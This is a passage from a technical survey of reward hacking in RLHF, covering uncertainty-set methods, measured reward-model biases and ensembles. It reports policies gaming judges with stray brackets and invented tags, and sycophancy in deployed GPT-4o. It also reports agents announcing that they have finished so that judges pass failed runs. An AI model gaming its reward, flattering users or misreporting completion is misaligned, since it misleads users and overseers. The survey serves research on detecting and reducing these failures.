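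The trained model had half a billion parameters and was evaluated with a separate, larger reward model. The regret method reached a peak improvement of 1.43 points, against 1.27 for GRPO, the standard algorithm on which it builds. Optimizing the worst-case reward over the same kind of set reached only 0.79. In the best version, the budget also grew as the policy moved away from the initial model. The comparison is good evidence that the older worst-case objective is too cautious. It is weaker evidence about shared errors, because the proxy and the evaluator both come from the DeBERTa family of language models and could have the same faults. The theorem that the regret method does at least as well as its rival assumes that the proxy ranks all responses correctly, which is not true of a proxy with a length bias.

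### Sharp peaks and flat ones

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make an assumption about the landscape of the reward. They suppose that the true reward changes gradually between similar responses, so that a sudden jump in the proxy is probably a mistake. Their method, gradient regularization, subtracts $\gamma\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2$ from the average proxy reward $J$, where the gradient is with respect to the language model's parameters $\theta$. To first order, this too is a worst case:

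$$J(\theta) - \gamma\lVert\nabla J(\theta)\rVert^2 \approx \min_u \Big\{J(\theta+u) + \frac{\lVert u\rVert^2}{4\gamma}\Big\}$$

The adversary nudges the policy's parameters in the most harmful direction, with a penalty on the squared size of the nudge. A policy on a narrow peak loses much more reward when nudged than one on a broad plateau. The penalty is the same in every direction in parameter space, so the uncertainty set is isotropic there. However, the nudges act on the policy and represent errors in the reward only indirectly.

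The link to reward error comes from pairs of similar responses. Let $L$ be the fastest rate at which the true reward can change with distance, and consider pairs at most a distance $s$ apart whose proxy rewards differ by more than $K > Ls$. If such pairs make up a share $q$ of those the policy produces, the proxy's Bradley–Terry loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least $2\,(\sigma(K)-\sigma(Ls))^2\,q$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With $K = 3$, $Ls = 0.5$ and $q = 10\%$, the excess is at least 0.02. The full argument assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, which text does not have, so for language models it is more a motivation than a proof.

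The experiments are more persuasive. In one, a model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on grade-school mathematics using scores from a language model judge. Its accuracy started at 37.5% and fell to 1.9% without regularization, but rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularization. In a smaller model's unregularized run, the gradient norm rose just as the policy began exploiting the judge with superfluous brackets and invented formatting tags. These are sharp errors in the intended sense, because adding a few symbols greatly changes the score but barely changes the quality of the answer.

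Gradient regularization also did best on general instructions. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the win rate against reference answers was 59.2%, compared with 52.8% for the KL penalty and 44.2% without regularization. GPT-4.1 Nano both provided the training preferences and judged the results. If it favours long answers, the reward model could learn that preference, and the final evaluation would count longer answers as an improvement.

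This method does not correct a length bias, for example. If the proxy adds half a point per hundred words, one extra word raises the score by only 0.005 points, so the bias creates no sharp jump in the proxy. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method might favour flat but wrong maxima and could even cause reward hacking as a result, though they did not observe this.

### The assumptions side by side

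| Method | Errors it assumes | Shape of the set | Errors it treats as impossible or negligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Average of $\exp(e/\beta)$ under the reference at most 1, up to a shift | Wider for rare responses, with the logarithm of their rarity | None outright, but the guarantee weakens sharply for rare, very large overratings |
| Ensemble minimum, or its soft version | True reward lies within the range of the members' scores | An interval for each response, as wide as the disagreement | Errors that all members share |
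| Ellipsoid from comparisons | Sampling error in the last-layer weights | Narrow along features that varied a lot in the data | Large errors on well-tested features, and distinctions missing from the last layer |
| Mahalanobis penalty | Weight errors scaled by the initial model's responses | Narrow along features that varied a lot in those responses | Large errors on features that ordinary responses vary in |
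| Chi-square penalty | Limited standard deviation under the reference policy | Ball, isotropic under the reference policy | Errors that are large on typical reference responses |
| Correction for random reversals | Labels reversed at a constant rate | One adjustable number | Errors that depend on the content of the response |
| KL ball around the comparisons | Wrong mix of comparisons | Reweightings of the existing data | Mistakes on which all annotators agree |
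| Wasserstein ball with $p = 1$ | Limited total error over all responses to a prompt | Ball that treats responses as interchangeable | Moderate errors across very many responses, unless the budget is huge |
| Gradient regularization | Sharp jumps between similar responses | Ball in the policy's parameter space | Broad, gradual errors, such as a steady bonus for length |

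## Measuring what reward models get wrong

Nobody can observe the true reward of a response, so its reward error is unknown too. Errors in comparisons are easier to measure. Take two responses to the same prompt, $y$ and $y'$, that are equally good but differ in one feature, such as length. The gap between their scores is then pure error:

$$\hat r(x,y') - \hat r(x,y) = e(x,y') - e(x,y)$$

In the linear model, the gap equals the weight error $\delta$ times the difference in features, so a pair that differs only in length reveals the error in the weight on length.

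### Building the pairs

Researchers edit a response to change one feature, such as length, because in ordinary pairs of long and short answers the longer one often contains more information or more lists. The editor is usually another language model, which may also tidy the grammar or shift the tone while it adds the padding. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) have the editor add the feature, then remove it from that rewrite. They then compare the two rewrites. Both have passed through the same editor, so its unintended changes largely cancel out.

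It is harder to guarantee that the two responses are equally good. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, take a response with bold text and remove the bold without changing the words. This works well for bold text but less well for lists or links, which may help the reader. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, mostly use questions with known answers and check whether a change of wording makes a reward model rank a wrong answer above a right one. Such a ranking is a mistake under almost any idea of quality, but the test only works for questions that have a right answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues ask three people to judge each pair and take the majority vote as the truth. This covers open-ended questions, but it counts any bias that people share as correct.

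Bharadwaj and colleagues report two rates. The skew rate is the share of pairs in which the edited response scores higher, and the miscalibration rate is the share in which the reward model and the human majority disagree. Both depend on which response the reward model scores higher, but not on how much higher. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, they found that when only one response contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model that attributed this preference entirely to jargon would add a bonus of $\log(0.544/0.456) = 0.18$ points. If the edited response in every test pair received that bonus and nothing else differed, the skew rate would be 100%, the same as for a bonus of 18 points. Even the smaller bonus can matter, because at $\beta = 0.1$ an extra 0.18 points makes a response 5.8 times as likely relative to an equally good one.

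Gaps in points also have to be compared with each model's scale. On RewardBench 2, a standard test set for reward models, good and bad responses differ by 10.7 points on average for one model that Fein and colleagues tested and by 2.8 points for another. A one-point error is therefore about a tenth of the average gap for the first model and over a third for the second, so a radius that suits the first may be far too large for the second.

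### Length

Fein and colleagues tested five public reward models. Three belong to the Skywork series, which applies the same training recipe to different base models, and one comes from AllenAI. These four were near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The fifth is an older model based on DeBERTa.

The length test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A language model solved each problem 100 times, and the test used one correct and one incorrect solution from those attempts. The same model then rewrote the correct solution at greater length. The correct solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the verbose ones 477. A reward model without a length bias should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct solution is the original or the verbose version.

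| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct solution | Accuracy, verbose correct solution | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

The DeBERTa model has the familiar bias toward longer solutions. It does no better than chance when the solutions are of similar length, and looks accurate only when the correct one is much longer. All four newer models err the other way, often scoring a short wrong solution above a long right one. Their developers curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. Some of the drop could be justified if the rewriting introduced mistakes into the solutions, but that seems unlikely to explain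 25 points.

The sign of the length bias also depends on how it is measured. AllenAI-Llama-8B has the largest verbosity penalty in the table, yet its RewardBench 2 scores rise with length (rank correlation 0.37), as do those of the other four models. These correlations pool responses to different prompts, so they reflect real differences in quality as well as the score shifts between prompts that never affect behaviour. Fein and colleagues also drew 64 responses to each prompt and correlated score with length within each prompt. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the correlation was then −0.06 on general instructions and +0.03 on GSM8K. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it was +0.13 on general instructions, even though padding lowered that model's accuracy on mathematics.

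The within-prompt correlation is what matters for optimization. Fein and colleagues also tried an earlier correction that fits the relationship between length and reward across all prompts. It cut the pooled correlation on general instructions from 0.32 to 0.04, but the average within-prompt correlation had a magnitude of 0.12, slightly larger than without the correction.

### Hedging and position

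Fein and colleagues tested for a bias against expressing uncertainty by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. A sensible reward model might score a direct correct answer above a hedged one, but should score both above any wrong answer. It should also score a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one. On four question sets, hedging the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, from 9.4 for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. On multiple-choice versions of the GSM8K problems, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer above the confident wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

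The preference for directness was just as strong when the answer was wrong. On the same problems, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged wrong answer above the same answer without the hedge in 0.7% of cases. The one exception among 20 combinations of model and question set was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions, where it scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time.

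To measure position bias on multiple-choice questions, Fein and colleagues moved the correct option through the list and recorded how often the reward model gave it the highest score. With options labelled A to D, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions was 27.7 points for DeBERTa on GSM8K and 0.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. With the options written out in a sentence, DeBERTa favoured the last option and the other four models favoured the first. The bias varied a great deal by subject even within one model. Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy differed by 24.3 points between first and last position on GSM8K and not at all on BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks.

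### Removing a direction from the activations

Let $h$ be a response's last-layer features, also called activations, so that its score in the linear model is $\hat w \cdot h$. To find the direction of a bias, Fein and colleagues average the activations of responses that have the feature, subtract the average for matched responses that lack it, and scale the difference to length one. Call the result $p$. They then delete the part of every response's activations that lies along $p$, an operation known as null-space projection:

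$$h_{\text{null}} = h - (p\cdot h)\,p, \qquad \hat w\cdot h_{\text{null}} = \big(\hat w - (\hat w\cdot p)\,p\big)\cdot h$$

The second equation shows that this has the same effect as deleting the reward model's weight along $p$. The method therefore assumes that the weight error lies along $p$ and that the true weight there is zero.

In the earlier toy case, the proxy weights on correctness and length are (1, 0.5). If $p$ is the pure length direction (0, 1), the projection returns the true weights, (1, 0). If the long examples used to find $p$ had also been more correct than the short ones, $p$ might be (0.6, 0.8). The projection would then return (0.4, −0.3), which removes most of the weight on correctness and penalizes length. Matched pairs prevent this, as long as the activations represent the two features separately.

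The projection worked well for length in most models. It reduced the change in the table above from +34.2 to +0.8 points for DeBERTa and from −25.0 to −6.4 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, but only from −7.5 to −5.5 for Skywork-Llama-8B. For hedging, accuracy penalties after the projection ranged from −3.6 to 1.8 points. The corrected models still tended to score direct answers above hedged ones when they could identify the right answer, but much less so when they could not, so the projection had removed a blanket penalty on hedging and kept some useful information. Results for position were mixed. The standard deviation on GSM8K fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points for DeBERTa, but only from 17.2 to 16.0 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B.

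A related test shows that a projection can remove too much. Fein and colleagues appended a label of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and checked whether the reward model favoured higher labels on the questions it could answer. After projection, the correlation between favouring higher labels and being able to answer rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing only half of the component kept the Llama model's correlation at 0.35.

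Removing the length direction had little effect on general quality. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models chose the best of 64 solutions to new GSM8K problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of this gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four, which are current models, changed by 0.2 points or less.

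Fein and colleagues ran a second check on whether one direction is enough. They trained a simple classifier to detect each feature from the activations, removed the direction it used and trained another. They scored each classifier by the chance that it ranks a random example with the feature above a random one without it, so 0.5 means guessing. For hedging, the score fell from between 0.81 and 1.00 to between 0.52 and 0.56 after one removal. For length, it fell from at least 0.84 to between 0.51 and 0.66, except in the smallest Skywork model, where it was still 0.77.

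### Model style and agreement with the user

Reward models may also favour text that resembles the output of particular language models. For a language model $m$, let $s_m(y\mid x)$ be the log-probability per byte that it assigns to a response. Fein and colleagues measure how typical a response is of $m$ by comparing this with the other models in a panel of ten:

$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y\mid x) - \operatorname{median}_{k\neq m}\, s_k(y\mid x)$$

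Across 4,800 responses, this quantity correlated only weakly with the reward, with an average magnitude of about 0.1. The correlation was sometimes larger for individual language models. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Skywork-Llama-8B gave lower scores to text typical of Llama 2 7B (−0.21), while DeBERTa gave it higher scores (+0.16).

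This is the weakest of the five tests because it does not hold quality fixed. Answers that resemble Qwen2.5-7B's may be better than answers that resemble an older model's. Fein and colleagues class style as a bias that resists linear correction, but they did not try projecting it out, and their case rests mostly on the argument that style is entangled with content. In the classifier test, style was detectable at 0.66 to 0.85 and fell to 0.53 to 0.62 after one removal, which is not very different from the result for position.

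The evidence about bias toward agreeing with the user is much better. Fein and colleagues took questions whose answers a reward model ranked correctly and added a sentence in which the user suggests a wrong answer. Skywork-Qwen-8B then scored the user's wrong answer highest in 24% of cases, AllenAI-Llama-8B in 58% and DeBERTa in 63%. DeBERTa's figure partly reflects instability, because it chose the right answer every time with no suggestion but only 60% of the time when the user suggested that answer.

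Projecting out the agreement direction removed good agreement along with bad. On MMLU, AllenAI-Llama-8B's rate of switching to a wrong suggestion fell from 50.0% to 36.2%, but its rate of accepting a correct suggestion on questions it had originally got wrong fell from 82.6% to 37.2%. On GSM8K, the projection made both rates worse. This is because a user's suggestion is often useful evidence, and agreeing is a mistake only when the user is wrong. A classifier trained to tell the two kinds of agreement apart scored only between 0.49 and 0.77. In the linear model, no single weight on agreement can be correct both when the user is right and when the user is wrong, so an error set with one direction for agreement will not describe this bias.

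### From labels to a sycophantic policy

The preference for agreement starts with the annotators. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this preference carries over to the policy.

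Consider a prompt that states a false belief, and divide the possible responses into those that agree with it and those that correct it. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the annotators exactly and data are unlimited, the average score gap between agreeing and correcting responses equals the average log-odds with which annotators prefer agreement. Optimization with a KL penalty then raises the share of agreeing responses exactly when

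$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\hat r/\beta} \,\big|\, \text{agrees}\big] > \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\hat r/\beta} \,\big|\, \text{corrects}\big]$$

When $\beta$ is large, optimization is weak and the direction depends on which group has the higher average score. When $\beta$ is small, the direction depends mostly on the highest scores in each group, so it can change.

For example, suppose the reference policy gives a single correction half the time and otherwise picks evenly among ten agreeing responses. Annotators prefer nine of these to the correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so crude that they prefer it only 1% of the time. If the correction scores 0, the nine each score 0.41 and the tenth scores −4.60. The agreeing responses therefore average −0.09, and an auditor who compared only average scores would predict a small improvement. At $\beta = 20$, the policy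 does agree very slightly less than half the time, but it agrees 57% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 82% at $\beta = 0.25$.

The size of the shift is also proportional to the starting policy's share of agreeing responses times its share of correcting ones, so a model that nearly always corrects the user has little sycophancy to amplify.

To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user expresses a mistaken belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on 30–40% of the prompts. They then applied best-of-n selection with a different language model. As $n$ grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. This is good evidence that the gap in average score predicts behaviour, and that agreement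 does not earn the same bonus on every prompt.

Bharadwaj and colleagues found a compatible result for flattery, using 100 prompts in which the user states an opinion. Four reward models chose the flattering response about as often as people did, but on individual pairs they disagreed with the human majority 41% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. Their overall rate was close to people's because errors in both directions mostly cancelled out. Three commercial language models used as judges were clearly biased toward flattery. They chose the flattering response in roughly 75–85% of cases, while people chose it in about 50%.

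OpenAI met the problem in production with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

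OpenAI called this an early assessment, and because it released several changes together, the effect of the ratings can't be isolated from this case. But the thumbs ratings came from the same users who wrote the prompts, so the case is consistent with a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues. They expect rewards to be more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, because someone with a misconception will tend to favour an answer that repeats it.

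The pre-release checks also could not separate flattery from quality. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. No evaluation required for release measured sycophancy, though some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off.

### Format, vocabulary and claims of success

Zhang and colleagues tested seven preference models on 200 pairs for each formatting pattern. The table lists five of these models and the share of pairs in which each favoured the version with the pattern. A model unaffected by the pattern would score 50%.

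| Preference model | Bold text | Lists | Emojis | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 75.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |
| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 58.0% |

Nearly all of the reward models give bold text a bonus. Two give emojis a strong bonus, but FsfairX gives them a strong penalty. Its training data contained slightly more emojis in the rejected responses than in the preferred ones.

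A small amount of data can create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues removed all examples with bold text from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. It favoured bold text in 57.5% of pairs. They then added pairs that differed only in bold text, with the bold version preferred. When these made up 0.7% of the data, at most about 500 pairs, the figure rose to 88%. Bold text was rarely tested in this dataset, so an ellipsoid built from the comparisons would have been comparatively wide in the direction of the error, whereas it is narrow for length. This way of building an uncertainty set can therefore suit some structured errors and miss others.

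A preference for a format isn't always an error. In the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people did so almost as often, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of pairs. The mismatch was much larger on pairs that differed in jargon or in how vague their claims were. On those, reward models disagreed with people more than half the time, which is worse than chance. Across all five features studied, a feature's presence correlated on average at −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the choices of a strong reward model.

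Some biases are so odd that nobody would think to test for them. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI eventually compared training outputs with and without "goblin" or "gremlin" on the same tasks. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality tended to score the outputs with these words higher. That personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". A bias in one narrow context can also change behaviour well outside it. During training, use of these words grew at nearly the same relative rate in samples without the personality prompt, where the reward did not apply, as in samples with it.

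Models that judge AI agents make a different one-sided error. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 vision-language models as judges of whether agents had completed tasks on a computer. The judges were much more likely to pass a failed run than to fail a successful one, especially when the agent announced that it had finished. On 284 hard cases, the average judge was right 52% of the time and the best less than 70%. Unlike the length bias, this error goes in the same direction in judges from different developers.

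### Different scores for equally good answers

Much of the variation in reward model scores follows no obvious feature of the responses. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt asking for the name of a 2019 Wimbledon winner, which has several correct answers because there are singles and doubles events. A widely used Skywork reward model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, both of whom won. It gave Jack Sock, who did not win, −18.8, slightly above Farah.

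Reward models can be oversensitive, giving clearly different scores to equally good responses. One study measured this separately from the ability to tell good answers from bad, testing four reward models on questions with several right answers. Discriminative ability is the chance that the better of two unequal responses scores clearly higher, and specificity is the chance that two equally good responses get nearly the same score. Scores counted as nearly the same if they differed by less than about a tenth of the spread of scores for that prompt. Discriminative ability was between 93% and 99%, while specificity was between 35% and 45%.

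A simple model shows how both can be true. Suppose quality comes in whole steps, each worth $s$ points, and the reward model adds to each response's score an independent error drawn uniformly from $-s/2$ to $s/2$. These errors never reverse the order of two unequal responses, so the reward model gets a perfect score on any benchmark that tests only such pairs. But the scores of two equally good responses differ by more than $\epsilon s$ with probability $(1-\epsilon)^2$, which is 81% for $\epsilon = 0.1$.

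These errors repeat every time a trained reward model scores the same response, whereas random measurement error changes with each measurement. A policy can therefore learn which equally good answers score higher. The errors look like noise in a list of scores, and an isotropic set would be a reasonable description if they had no pattern, but the Wimbledon scores may have one. A second reward model, ArmoRM, scored both singles champions above all four doubles champions, which could be a preference for famous names.

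Viswanathan and colleagues showed the danger by building reward models with a known mixture of errors. For one model, 80% of the training pairs rewarded following instructions and 20% rewarded hedging between equally correct answers. A policy trained with that reward model first got better at following instructions, then got worse, filling its answers with the word "possibly".

One proposed remedy is to treat nearby scores as ties. The method scores each response four times with random parts of the network switched off, uses the spread to group responses it can't distinguish, and gives each group one score. For the Skywork model, this raised specificity from 42% to 53% and lowered discriminative ability from 99% to 97%. For another model, GRM, specificity rose from 41% to 79%, but discriminative ability fell from 97% to 83%. Simply averaging the four scores did not help. In reinforcement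 learning on one base model, the grouped scores beat the original ones by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and were never significantly worse.

An auditor can estimate how much of the error has a known structure by fitting a model that predicts the score gaps between equally good responses from a list of features, then measuring what the features leave unexplained. This remainder is an upper limit on the noise, because it also contains the effects of any features missing from the list. For example, the effect of mentioning goblins would have been part of the remainder before OpenAI's investigation.

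### Sign, source and context

| Bias | Sign | Likely source | Does one direction capture it? | Dependence on context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Bonus in the DeBERTa model, penalty for padded mathematics in four newer ones | Preference data, and probably overcorrection in newer models | Mostly | Strong: one model rewards length on general instructions and penalizes it in mathematics |
| Hedging | Penalty in nearly every test | Not traced | Yes | Moderate: one model reverses on one question set |
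| Position in a list | Last option favoured by DeBERTa, first by the others | Not traced | In some models | Strong: from 0 to 24 points within one model |
| Model style | Varies by reward model, but positive for Qwen2.5-7B in all five | Possibly model-written training data | Claimed not to, but nobody tried removing it | Probably strong |
| Agreement with a false belief | Bonus on 30–40% of prompts, penalty on the rest | Annotators' and users' preference for agreement | No | Strong: depends on whether the user is right |
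| Bold text and lists | Usually a bonus | Imbalances in preference data, even very small ones | Not tested | Varies by reward model, and people largely share the preference for lists |
| Jargon and vagueness | Bonus | For jargon, a slight imbalance in the labels | Not tested | Not measured |
| Unequal scores for equal answers | No consistent sign | Imperfect training and preferences unrelated to quality | No single feature identified | Strong: varies from prompt to prompt |

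## Checking whether the uncertainty estimate sees the shared errors

Pessimism corrects a mistake only if the uncertainty estimate is larger where the mistake is. Suppose $y$ and $y'$ are equally good responses, but the reward model scores $y'$ higher. A method that subtracts $\lambda$ times an uncertainty estimate $u$ from each score cancels this advantage only if

$$\lambda\,\big[u(x,y') - u(x,y)\big] \;\ge\; \hat r(x,y') - \hat r(x,y)$$

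If $\lambda = 1$ and a padded answer scores one point too high, the uncertainty estimate has to be a full point higher for the padded answer than for the original to offset the error. This is easy to check with matched pairs that differ in one feature, because the pairs let us measure the error and the method gives the difference in uncertainty directly.

Most papers on pessimism leave this condition implicit. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, states a version of it formally, assuming that the expected size of the reward error is at most $f(\sigma_m, \sigma_h)$, where $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement within an ensemble of value estimates, $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement among annotators, and $f$ increases with both. For the method to be safe, $f$ must also be small when both are zero, which rules out large errors on which models and annotators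 agree. Singha's method cut visits to deceptive high-reward squares in a grid world by 93.6%. But the experiments cover only grid worlds and simulated robots, with synthetic annotators, so they provide little evidence that the assumption holds for language models.

### Two early studies of ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxy reward models on identical data. The proxies differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. They had 44 million parameters each in the main experiments. A reward model with 7 billion parameters served as the true reward and labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the dataset, Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

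They tested best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 candidates. Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles raised the final true reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Taking the minimum score, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean, left no visible overoptimization. Using the mean alone still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. Under reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty ($\beta = 0.01$). A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably lowered the final true reward.

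Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained T5 language models from scratch at three sizes, with five random seeds per size, and fine-tuned each one five times per task, producing 25 reward models for each size and task. For helpful dialogue and Reddit post summarization, the reward models learned from human preferences. For news summarization, they learned to judge whether a summary was consistent with its source.

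The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points, but their choices differed a lot. Pairs of the largest summarization models agreed on the best of 16 summaries 57% of the time when they came from the same pretraining run and 40% when they didn't.

Averaging five reward models improved the selected responses, especially when they came from different pretraining runs. The table shows how often a larger reward model scored the selected response above one from the starting policy.

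| Task | Single reward model | Five, same pretraining | Five, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best of 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpful dialogue, best of 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Reinforcement learning applied stronger optimization, and using reward models from five pretraining runs reduced the resulting decline but did not prevent it. With the smallest reward models, weakening the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the evaluator's average score for Reddit summaries from −0.46 to −1.78 with a single reward model, and from −0.34 to −0.82 with five pretraining runs.

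Eisenstein and colleagues then examined the trained policies' outputs. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists, and training against any one of three of the five members alone had the same result. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied from the post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid factual mistakes. On both summarization tasks, policies trained against individual members changed in the same way as the one trained against the ensemble.

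The source of the labels probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. In the experiments by Coste and colleagues, the true reward was a large model that also produced the labels. If it favoured long answers, long answers were better by definition, so the labels couldn't contain a consistent bias. Their only errors were random reversals, unrelated to the content of a response. At the start of reinforcement learning, the variance among the five members was much higher with these noisy labels than with clean ones, so penalizing variance targeted the kind of error that the experiment had added.

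Human labels carry the annotators' common tastes into every reward model trained on them, so the cautious rules have little disagreement about those tastes to act on. Coste and colleagues note that taking the minimum prevents overoptimization as long as at least one member does not overestimate the reward. A shared bias breaks this condition because it leads every member to overestimate the same responses. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since the two studies also used different models, tasks and training lengths. Someone could test it by adding a consistent bonus for length to the synthetic labels and repeating the comparison.

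### Shared error and disagreement

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much error an ensemble removes and how much of the rest its members' disagreement can reveal. Their judges can be reward models or language models that give scores, all converted to a common scale. Judge $j$ gives a response the score

$$r_j(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b_j(x) + e_j(x,y)$$

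where $b_j$ is the judge's constant offset for the prompt and $e_j$ is an error that varies between responses and averages zero. The offsets are harmless to selection but inflate the disagreement, since two judges with different offsets will differ on every response even if they rank them identically. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this problem with a training penalty that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

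Suppose there are $J$ judges whose errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average pairwise correlation $\rho$. The variance of their mean error $\bar e$ is the sum of $J$ variances and $J(J-1)$ covariances, divided by $J^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\Big(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\Big)$$

Let $D$ be the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean. If the judges have the same offsets, the expected disagreement is

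$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho)$$

The two quantities add up to $\sigma^2$. If the judges' errors become more correlated, disagreement falls by exactly as much as the variance of the mean error rises.

For five judges with a correlation of 0.5, the mean keeps $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 60\%$ of a single judge's error variance. Five independent judges would leave only 20%. Dividing $\sigma^2$ by the variance of the mean error gives the effective number of judges:

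$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

Here it is $5/3$, or about 1.7. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise it above 2, because they all share half of the error variance.

| Correlation among five judges | Error variance left in the mean | Disagreement | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 92% | 8% | 1.1 |

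If each judge is equally accurate in all three cases, a method that penalizes disagreement applies the smallest penalty when the mean is least reliable.

No statistic computed from the judges' scores can separate an error they all share from the true reward. If $h(x,y)$ is any function that averages zero over the responses to each prompt, adding $h$ to the true reward and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. For example, if every judge scores long answers one point above short ones, long answers may be one point better, or they may be no better and every judge may have the same length bias. The scores and the disagreement between judges are the same in both cases. Afrin and Shihab conclude that measuring the shared error requires either evidence from outside the ensemble or extra assumptions about the structure of the errors.

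### How search exploits what remains

The variance describes typical responses, but optimization looks for exceptional ones. Suppose best-of-n selection draws $K$ candidates and returns the one with the highest mean score. Let $v$ be the variance of the mean error, and suppose that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with that variance. For any $t > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k \bar e_k\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{t}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{t\bar e_k}\big] \;\le\; \frac{\log K}{t} + \frac{t\,v}{2}$$

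The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\log K / v}$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k \bar e_k\big] \le \sqrt{2\,v\log K}$$

Apart from the harmless prompt offset, the mean score therefore overstates the quality of the selected response by at most this amount on average. The expected loss in true reward, compared with the best of the $K$ candidates, is at most twice that amount.

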